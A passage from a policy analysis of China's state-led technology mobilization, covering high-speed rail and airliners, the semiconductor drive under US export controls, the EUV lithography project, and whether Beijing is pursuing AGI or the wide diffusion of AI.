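He did make such a call ten days later, at a Politburo session on "future industries". CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates the official summary, in which Xi says China must "fully leverage the advantages of the new national system". In the full text of the speech, he also calls for "unconventional measures" to break foreign chokeholds. But the main fields he lists are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain–computer interfaces, 6G and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). Large AI models are not on the list. He also asks for systems to monitor and respond to new risks, including loss of control over technology.

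The five-year plan followed in March. It is powerful partly because lower-level plans must obey higher ones, as Xi told officials in his 20 January speech. A priority in the national plan therefore passes down into the plans of ministries, provinces and cities. AI is much more prominent in the new plan than in the previous one. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of it, against six in the 2021 plan.

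In the plan, Beijing reserves "unconventional measures" for fields such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software. The next section lists AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy under the milder heading of strategic frontiers. The plan also includes a short passage on exploring paths toward general AI. This suggests that China's leaders are mobilizing more urgently for the chips and software that AI needs than for any particular kind of AI.

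The pooled national computing network is the clearest case of the state doing something that companies could not easily do alone. Local governments rushed to build data centers to meet their targets, often with little regard for demand or the electricity supply. Many are now partly idle while companies elsewhere are short of computing power. The network is meant to find the spare capacity and send work to it.

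Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that pooling computing power appeals to Beijing because better coordination can get more work out of the hardware China already has, and the state is good at coordination. Only about 28 percent of Chinese computing takes place in the cloud, by one state-backed estimate, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. The rest of China's computing is scattered across small installations that compete for the same scarce chips. But pooling adds no new chips, and it suits many small jobs better than training one very large model, which needs thousands of chips with extremely fast connections between them.

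### Fast trains and slow engines

High-speed rail is the best civilian example of the system working. China's own early designs had proved unreliable, so in 2004 the Ministry of Railways invited foreign manufacturers to sell it trains. The ministry had strong bargaining power because it was the only buyer in what would become the world's largest market. To win an order, a foreign company had to work with a Chinese factory and hand over technology. Japanese, German, French and Canadian manufacturers took part, each knowing that a rival would accept if it refused.

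The first 350-kilometer-an-hour rail line opened between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008, and Chinese engineers later developed their own trains. The high-speed network now exceeds 45,000 kilometers, more than the rest of the world combined. Building it has left the national railway company with trillions of yuan in debt. A collision near Wenzhou in 2011 killed 40 people.

China has progressed more slowly with airliners. In 2008 it founded a state company to build them, and the company's C919, a rival to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, carried its first paying passengers in 2023. The Jamestown Foundation lists the C919 among the achievements Beijing credits to the new-type system. But an American–French venture makes the plane's engines, and Washington suspended their export for several weeks in 2025. Chinese engineers are developing a replacement, though the Academy of Engineering's 2019 comparison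 put aircraft engines in the bottom group, along with industrial software. The academy rated airliners somewhat higher, and in its 2023 update it expected them to join the world's advanced ranks by 2030.

The state backed both the train and jet engine projects, and it had a large home market for both. The projects differed mostly in what China could buy and how hard it was to prove that the product worked. Foreign train makers sold their designs and taught Chinese factories to build them. Jet engine makers sell engines but guard the knowledge of how to make them. An engine's turbine blades have to survive thousands of hours of spinning in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Much of the skill lies in materials and manufacturing methods that engineers improve over decades of use.

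The railway ministry could also test trains on its own tracks and decide for itself when they were good enough. An airliner has to satisfy foreign regulators before it can fly widely abroad, and it takes years of flying to show that it is reliable. The state can pay for more test engines, but it can do little to shorten the tests. Schaefer similarly thinks the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips.

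### Waste, copying and original research

Xi is among the system's sharper critics. In his January speeches he warned local officials against rushing into fashionable projects, "burning money" and building vanity projects. He also complained that officials at each level raise the targets they receive from above. This helps explain how a reasonable national goal can turn into dozens of similar data centers. A mayor who builds one can show his superiors a result, and if it sits idle, his successor may bear the cost.

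Defenders can reply that some of this waste is unavoidable when a country moves fast, and solar power is a good example. Jeremy Wallace, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, notes in DigiChina's collection that China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years and can now make 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. He calls the green technology revolution "a huge mess that just might save the world". Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, adds that China's hierarchy can quickly align laws, permits and local trials once it decides an industry matters. Driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States.

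The defense works better for solar panels than for computing. Surplus panels become cheap exports that generate power for decades. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so much of the money spent on a data center is wasted if it stands idle for three years.

The criticism of China's original research is more serious. China has built more large scientific facilities than any other country, but Cheung judges that only a handful are world class. He expects a world-class system for original research to take another one or two decades. Beijing replies that it has recognized the problem and is spending to fix it. Total research spending has reached 2.8 percent of GDP, according to the five-year plan, though the United States spends more, about 3.45 percent. In April 2026 Xi told scientists at a meeting chaired by Ding that basic research should receive a growing share of research spending.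 Chinese media have also claimed that the list of 35 chokepoints had shrunk to 14 by 2023.

Most of the progress on that list is in making things that already exist elsewhere, which the whole-nation system has always done best. The list is weaker evidence that the system can find something new.

### When the slogan moves money

"Whole-nation" is often just a slogan. Officials apply it to successes as varied as space missions, vaccines and airliners, sometimes after the event, so the label does little to explain them. Murphy describes the five-year plan as "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Even a Politburo study session can be a poor guide to spending. About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have concerned technology, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026), which is too many for each to have started a crash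 program.

The phrase "whole-nation system" means more when it comes with a named task, someone senior enough to overrule ministries, and money or equipment taken from other uses. The bomb program had all three, while AI today has some of them. Cheap electricity, bank loans and government contracts already influence what companies build, but companies still decide most of what to do with their own researchers and chips. The five-year plan commits the government only to feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that a crash program would need.

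## What does the semiconductor drive show about how Beijing reacts to pressure?

China's semiconductor drive is the closest the whole-nation system comes to a crash program. It has a named task, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee in charge and a great deal of money. The United States has also pressed China harder over chips than over any other technology. China's reactions to American moves on chips are therefore the best recent evidence on whether Beijing would answer an American AGI program with one of its own.

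### A goal older than the controls

China wanted an advanced chip industry even when it could still buy nearly everything it needed abroad. A 2006 national science plan made chipmaking equipment one of its major projects. In June 2014 the State Council set a goal of bringing the main parts of the industry to an advanced international level by 2030. Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan, called for the country to produce 70 percent of its core components and basic materials domestically within ten years.

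In September 2014 the government founded the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. It has since added two more:

| Fund | Founded | Capital | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | 0.22% |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | 0.21% |
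| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) | 0.25% |

Some of the early money went to Yangtze Memory, which makes flash memory, and to SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Both filled their plants with American, Dutch and Japanese machines, because the Chinese ones were worse or did not exist. Cheung writes that in Xi's first term the leadership assumed China would keep its access to advanced countries' technology.

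### From ZTE to the export controls

The first serious challenge to that assumption came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. Trump lifted the ban in July, after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its management. *Science and Technology Daily* began its series on chokepoint technologies days after the ban took effect.

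That same year, Washington started pressing the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC had ordered one, but it never arrived.

Washington then turned to Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment and designs its own chips. From May 2019 American companies needed a license to sell to it. A year later the Commerce Department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment, and in September 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped producing for Huawei. The Commerce Department added SMIC to its restricted list that December.

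The measures of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China instead of single companies. They barred sales of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment needed to make advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, which stayed under one of the limits. A year later the Commerce Department closed this loophole. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. The rules also extended license requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through those countries.

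Beijing responded to the controls partly with money, including the third fund, and partly by bargaining. Chinese leaders regularly asked for the controls to be lifted. At AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on safety to removing the controls, according to former American officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

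In 2025 Beijing also used its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. On 29 September Washington extended its trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on its lists. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes the rule as closing a loophole. Ten days later China announced sweeping new controls on rare-earth exports. At the end of October each side suspended its measure for a year, which the US treasury secretary called an exchange, according to Telegraph India's *Trump and Xi announce pause on rare earth controls*. Beijing could respond within days when it had something Washington needed, but replacing foreign chips takes years.

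### When Washington relented

Beijing's reaction to American concessions reveals as much about its motives as its reaction to the controls. In 2025 Trump banned and then allowed exports of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip designed to comply with the export controls. From about August, Beijing in effect blocked the sales. In December Trump offered the H200, which has about six times the H20's performance, and Chinese companies ordered more than two million.

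In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told customs agents that Nvidia's H200 chip was not permitted, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. A person briefed on the orders described them as "basically a ban for now", according to The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. Officials also considered requiring companies to buy a set share of Chinese chips along with any H200s, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

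Beijing later loosened the ban slightly. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, and the unofficial price of an H200 server in China had tripled in a year. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*.

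The day before, Washington had restricted another source of computing power. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could rent time on them in data centers abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 H200s are enough to exceed the limit. The president of Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

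China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and the Chinese summary of their talks did not mention chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* attributes the restraint partly to Beijing's view of Trump as a check on officials who want to go further. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. China had also suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics and weapons, and the suspension was due to end in late November. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* warned that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

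### What the drive has produced

The drive's best-known success is the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that Huawei began selling in August 2023, while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. Analysts who took it apart found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometer process, two generations behind TSMC's best but better than many in Washington had thought SMIC could produce in quantity. ("7-nanometer" names a generation of chip technology, not a measurement of any part of the chip.) Analysts had identified an earlier version of the process in July 2022, in bitcoin-mining chips made by SMIC, so the company had reached this level before that October's controls.

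AI chips are a harder test, because they are larger and buyers need them in huge numbers. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). SMIC makes the chip and plans to expand its advanced production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month. But it still gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of the units produced of Huawei's previous AI chip worked, twice the share of a year before.

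The new output falls short of demand. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September Huawei brought forward its next AI training chip by nine months, while admitting that it could not supply enough. Huawei raised the price of one current model, the 950DT, by 60 percent because components were scarce, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 of these chips in a single data center in Inner Mongolia.

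The drive has been less successful than market share suggests. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take almost 80 percent of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026, The Korea Times reports. Part of that share is due to Beijing keeping out Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne says Chinese chips still cannot match. The H200s stored in Hong Kong amount to four-fifths of Huawei's production target for the 950PR.

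The gap is widest in training, which takes far more computing power at once than running a finished model. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, a model it had adapted to run on Huawei chips. Sources cited in ServerNews' *На фоне торговой войны США и Китая Huawei прогнозирует рост выручки* (2026) said DeepSeek had still done most of the model's training on Nvidia chips.

### The lithography machine

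The hardest part of the drive is replacing ASML's lithography machines, which use light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers, so they can print much finer lines in one pass. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, which is slower and spoils more chips.

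China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) identifies the manufacturer as Aishengna, a little-known state company. Shanghai investors founded it in August 2023, and it has absorbed teams from China's main lithography firms. It reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's, which Chinese chipmakers are still buying in large numbers.

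The EUV project resembles the bomb program more than any other part of the drive does. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into plasma hot enough to give off extreme ultraviolet light, which mirrors then focus. The prototype produces this light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip.

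The government runs the project as part of a chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers in companies and state institutes across the country. An optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun worked out how to bring the light into the machine's optical system. Another of the academy's optics institutes, in Shanghai, has a team working on light sources under Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on them. As in the 1960s, the project divides the work among institutes and depends on scientists with foreign experience. Huawei's role is new, since Mao's planners had no private company that could have coordinated the work.

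Secrecy is strict. Former ASML engineers received identity cards with false names and had to use those names even with colleagues they already knew. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart so that few employees know what the others are doing. Many employees sleep at work during the week. About 100 recent graduates take apart lithography machines and put them back together in front of cameras, earning a bonus for each component they reassemble. The drive to recruit the former ASML engineers began in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan.

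The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Even 2030 may be optimistic for commercial production. ASML had a prototype in 2001 but didn't get to commercial chips until 2019. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean expert on EUV, said that China could build a demonstration machine but was unlikely to have one for mass production within ten years. The mirrors are a particular problem because only the German company Zeiss makes them precisely enough.

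Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from a few anonymous people. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date. The same month a Chinese start-up exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed power of 15 watts. ASML was introducing sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The start-up's device is weak evidence about the machine in Shenzhen, which may be further along.

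### Waste and corruption

The worst failure was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). Founders with no experience making chips started the company in November 2017 with support from a district government in Wuhan. They announced an investment of 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as the entire first Big Fund, and promised to make some of the most advanced chips in China. They hired TSMC's former head of research and in December 2019 held a ceremony for the arrival of a DUV machine from ASML. Within weeks they pledged the machine to a bank as collateral for a loan. The district took over the company in late 2020. A few months later the company dismissed its staff, without having put a chip into commercial production.

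The founders got so far because the local officials who backed them wanted a chip factory and could not judge whether the founders could build one. But larger and better-informed investors failed too. Tsinghua Unigroup, then the parent company of Yangtze Memory, borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its debts in November 2020. In the summer of 2022 the Party's investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president, Ding Wenwu, and several managers at the firm that invested the fund's money. In 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

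These investigations did not end the drive. Less than two years later, Beijing set up the third and largest fund, and the big state banks supplied much of the capital. Beijing seems to have concluded that it needed more honest managers rather than less spending.

### What did the controls change?

American pressure may have created the mobilization, or it may have sped up China's existing effort to build its own chip industry.

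The Big Fund supports the second reading. Its first round came four years before the ZTE ban. The second followed the measures against ZTE and Huawei, but it was not necessarily a response to them. *Bloomberg* reported in March 2018, several weeks before the ZTE ban, that the fund was trying to raise up to 200 billion yuan, almost exactly what it eventually raised. The third round was the largest, but it was only slightly larger than the first as a share of GDP, because China's economy had more than doubled since 2014. The size and timing of the rounds therefore show no clear change after the pressure began, though other support for chips, such as bank loans, tax breaks or local subsidies, may have grown faster.

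The EUV project is the best evidence that pressure created something new. China had funded EUV research before, but the recruitment drive started in 2019, after Washington had begun to keep ASML's machines out of China. SMIC had been willing to buy one, and if it had arrived, China would have had much less reason to hide engineers under false names to copy it. The EUV project is also the program that most resembles Two Bombs, One Satellite, and it began after a foreign supplier withdrew, much as Project 596 did.

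The largest change was in what companies were willing to do. Beijing had tried for years to get Chinese factories to use Chinese equipment, but a factory that did so risked spoiling its chips to help a supplier improve. Once Washington could cut off foreign machines and spare parts, factories had a reason to buy Chinese machines as insurance. Huawei changed the most, because until 2020 it could have TSMC make its chips, and afterwards it had to help build a Chinese chip industry or leave the market for advanced phones.

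Pressure from abroad gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic products, but whenever it eased, the state had to apply pressure itself. When Washington offered Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese companies ordered millions and stopped only when Beijing ordered them to. Beijing also now requires companies building new chip factories to show that at least half of their equipment is Chinese, according to The Decoder, and eventually wants to reach 100 percent.

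The goal changed too, though less. Since 2015, China had wanted to produce most of its own components. It now seems to want a supply chain with no American involvement, which is much harder and makes little commercial sense unless war or a complete cutoff is a real possibility. Cheung traces this to a broader change in how Chinese leaders see the world. They now plan on the assumption that their access to Western technology is ending permanently, and in May 2023 Xi told national security officials to adopt "extreme thinking".

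Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that the drive no longer depends on the pressure that intensified it. The refusal could instead have been a bargaining tactic, and The Business Times reported at the time that the motive was unclear, but the limits were still in place ten months later. Chinese leaders could also reasonably have expected Washington to change its mind again, as the November rule suggests it did. Either way, a concession did not undo the effect of the earlier threat. If an American AGI program set off a Chinese one, canceling the American program might not stop the Chinese one.

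Export controls made China try harder, but the extra effort did not necessarily mean faster progress, because the controls also gave it less to work with. The people who described the EUV project to Reuters said that the restrictions had slowed China's chip industry for years. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis of Chinese AI policy, estimates that controls on equipment delayed the mass production of Chinese AI chips by years, though it expects parts of the industry to end up stronger. ASML's finance chief has warned that tighter American rules would push China to make its own tools, The Vanguard USA reported. But ASML has a stake in that argument, since China brought in about 16 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026, and Beijing was pushing for Chinese tools anyway.

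### Denial and example

Export controls cut companies off from products they were using, whereas a US crash program for AGI would only set an example that Chinese companies and their government could follow or ignore. DeepSeek and Alibaba could train and sell the same models after the announcement as before it. No company would be forced to build a replacement to stay in business, as Huawei was in 2020. The state would therefore have to provide more of the motive, and probably more of the money, than it did for chips.

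China also knows that its goal in lithography is feasible, as it did with the bomb. Its engineers can even buy old ASML machines at auction, take them apart and hire people who built them. There is no existing AGI to learn from in this way, so a Chinese leader who approved a program to build one would be relying on an American bet that it is possible.

The chip record could also lead people to underestimate Beijing's reaction. A country that falls behind in chips can catch up later, at a cost. If Chinese leaders thought they could not catch up later in AGI, they might act more urgently than they ever have over chips.

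An American program would probably both give Beijing an example to follow and deny it technology. If Washington put AGI at the center of its national security, it would have a strong reason to further tighten its controls on chips and rented computing power. The record since 2018 is a direct guide to how Beijing would respond to those controls. It suggests that Beijing would put more money and people into domestic chips, threaten to hold back minerals, and keep up the effort even if Washington later relented. Beijing could do all of this without starting a program to build AGI.

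## Is Beijing pursuing AGI now, or the wide use of AI?

Beijing is pursuing both, but it puts much more effort into the wide use of AI. China's leaders have set targets and deadlines for diffusion, the spread of AI through the whole economy. They have announced none for AGI, although they fund research on general AI and several of the country's best AI companies say AGI is their goal. Specialists disagree about how much the AGI effort matters, partly because they interpret one Chinese term differently.

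### What 通用人工智能 means

The term can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", because 通用 means "all-purpose" or "in general use". General-purpose AI includes a chatbot that handles many tasks, but not a system that only recognizes faces.

The dispute began in April 2023, when the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had never used the term before. In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, set out both readings in a staged debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that ChatGPT had appeared five months before the statement, everyone in the field was talking about AGI, and officials would surely have discussed human-level AI before using such a term.

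The Skeptic looks at what followed the Politburo's statement. Party newspapers often explain a new phrase after a major meeting, and a couple of months later an article in *People's Daily* referred to the statement and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialized AI. The article described general-purpose AI as systems that can do several kinds of task, and said they were at an "early stage". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. The ministry described projects to build data centers with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters.

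The Skeptic has the better reading of 2023, but the meaning of 通用人工智能 varies with the speaker. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry have backed since 2020, tries to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person, which is close to AGI. In January 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator discussed 通用人工智能 together with superintelligence in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" and says companies around the world are racing to develop it. Reading the term as a versatile chatbot would make little sense in that context.

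Readers therefore have to work out from context what the term means in each document. When a province uses it for a contest in industrial applications, the term probably means something much less than AGI.

### What the leadership has asked for

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation (2025) traces an AGI program back to this plan and notes that the plan's research topics include mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). But he also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, which seems to contradict his own quotation.

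General AI was at most a minor topic in that period. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that Beijing's priorities then were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. A much-publicized state "megaproject" for AI divided about $300 million among dozens of small research projects.

The "AI+" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, is far more concrete. Its aim is to add AI to existing activities, from scientific research and manufacturing to consumer goods and government. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

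All of these targets measure use, and China could meet them without building AGI. Johnson nevertheless concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". None of the passages he quotes from the plan contains the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能. His reading depends on counting agents and large models as steps toward AGI. They may be, but a ministry can want factories to use them without pursuing AGI.

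The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has the same emphasis. It lists China's advantages in AI as plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many places to apply the technology, and it calls for expanding AI+. The plan's short passage on exploring paths toward general AI is weak evidence of a new ambition, because the Beijing city government used similar wording in 2023, when it also wanted to apply general AI to medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

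Xi gave his fullest public account of AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and he did not mention AGI. He said AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity", according to the official English text (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He praised the AI+ initiative, encouraged open source and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and for better measures to "forestall loss of control".

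Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in another DigiChina forum, believes this was the first time Xi had spoken specifically of losing control of AI. In January he had warned of losing control of future technologies in general. Kendra Schaefer took his support for open source as a sign that Beijing was not ready to abandon it, even though models were becoming more expensive to train and riskier to release.

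Xi's silence about AGI proves little by itself, because he was speaking to foreign governments and would hardly have announced a race there even if he planned one. But Beijing gives its own officials much the same message. In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines on advanced industry, which Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* summarized. They called for full implementation of AI+, including AI phones, connected cars and humanoid robots, and for using the new-type whole-nation system to speed up "landmark products". They also told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech sectors and threatened to hold them to account for large losses from blind investment, which a government preparing an all-out push for AGI probably wouldn't do.

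One explanation is that China's leaders regard AI as a normal technology. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded a few days after the speech, Aqib Zakaria compares their attitude to AI with their attitude to the internet. He says they want AI to spread as widely as possible and to have good security, and see no contradiction between the two. His colleague Jordan Schneider warns that this view could prove badly wrong within months, and that the government would then change course.

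Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (June 2026), an essay in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, supports this explanation. Yang calls AI a new kind of production tool and writes that people do not want it to be another mind, independent of their own. He thinks competition is moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China is strong. He hopes China will escape the Western habit of piling up computing power and electricity. Yang also wants original breakthroughs and complains that China has grown used to following others, but he expects practical problems in Chinese industry to lead to those breakthroughs.

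### What the companies want

Company founders speak about AGI much more directly than officials do. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, says his company does AGI-related research on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned with human aims.

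Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI his company's ultimate goal and given a commercial reason. He expects AGI to have more than 80 percent of human capabilities. He argues that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, AGI would create the world's largest industry. By September 2025 he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Founders have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions, because a grand goal attracts researchers and investors, but some have backed theirs with money. Liang funded DeepSeek for years from his hedge fund. When the company raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from outside in 2026, he put in 20 billion yuan of his own to keep control, according to Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk. Moonshot has shown less interest in selling products than its rivals have.

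Chinese companies have also taken up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with American companies. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views posted on the online forum LessWrong. The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu is at least one exception. Others doubt even AGI. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, has said that today's most powerful AI is far from it and that nobody knows how to get there.

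Beijing does not necessarily share the founders' goals. In early 2025 Liang met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the government's annual work report, which went on to promise wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers. ChinaTalk's Skeptic remarks that if Liang asked for a push toward AGI, he seems not to have got one. Since then, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has taken part in the 2026 funding round of Liang's company, DeepSeek, so public money now supports a company whose stated goal is AGI. But Zhang notes that Liang could have taken far more money from state funds than he did.

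### Money and computing power

Training frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, takes enormous computing power, so spending is a useful check on what governments and companies claim to want. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Schneider uses a rougher estimate, that the world outside China has ten times China's computing power. The two computing estimates do not quite agree, since the world outside China includes the United States, but both show a large gap.

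Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years from 2025 was the largest such investment that any private Chinese company had announced. It averages about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $206 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times as much.

The state also spreads its money across many technologies. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money is for chips, data and algorithms, as well as robots, drones, biological manufacturing and new materials. Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, planned to spend about $100 billion a year on computing power alone. State banks prefer mature technologies to unproven ones, as ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out.

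Low spending could mean that China doesn't want AGI enough or that it cannot buy what AGI requires. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if export controls did not keep them from getting the chips. The Skeptic answers that China lacked conviction more than chips, because it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small and often idle data centers.

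That answer is now out of date in one respect. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia would hold well over 100,000 chips, so at least one company is convinced enough to build on that scale. The state's behavior still supports the Skeptic's view, since Beijing continues to hold back Nvidia's H200 chips. In November Zhipu reportedly delayed new models because it could no longer rent enough advanced chips abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

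Schneider connects Beijing's refusal of American chips to how quickly it expects AI to develop. A government that expects AI to develop over decades can make its companies wait for domestic chips, but one that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would win, would have strong reason to let the H200s in. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Beijing is not racing to build AGI now, though it might still be interested in AGI and want its own supply of chips before it tries.

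### One strategy or two?

Johnson's best argument is that frontier research and diffusion are "inseparable pillars" of a single strategy, so Beijing need not choose between pursuing AGI and spreading the use of AI. Diffusion brings growth and revenue, and it strengthens the Party's claim to govern well. Frontier research ensures China's control of the technology it depends on and keeps open the possibility of AGI. If he is right, a plan that emphasizes AI phones and factory robots is also part of an effort to build AGI, because the companies that sell these products use the revenue and experience to build better models.

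He supports this with a long list of institutions and programs, including the Beijing institute, a three-year plan for general AI in Anhui province, a research center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a 2025 program in Shanghai. He also cites Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 about seizing the initiative and winning the advantage in AI.

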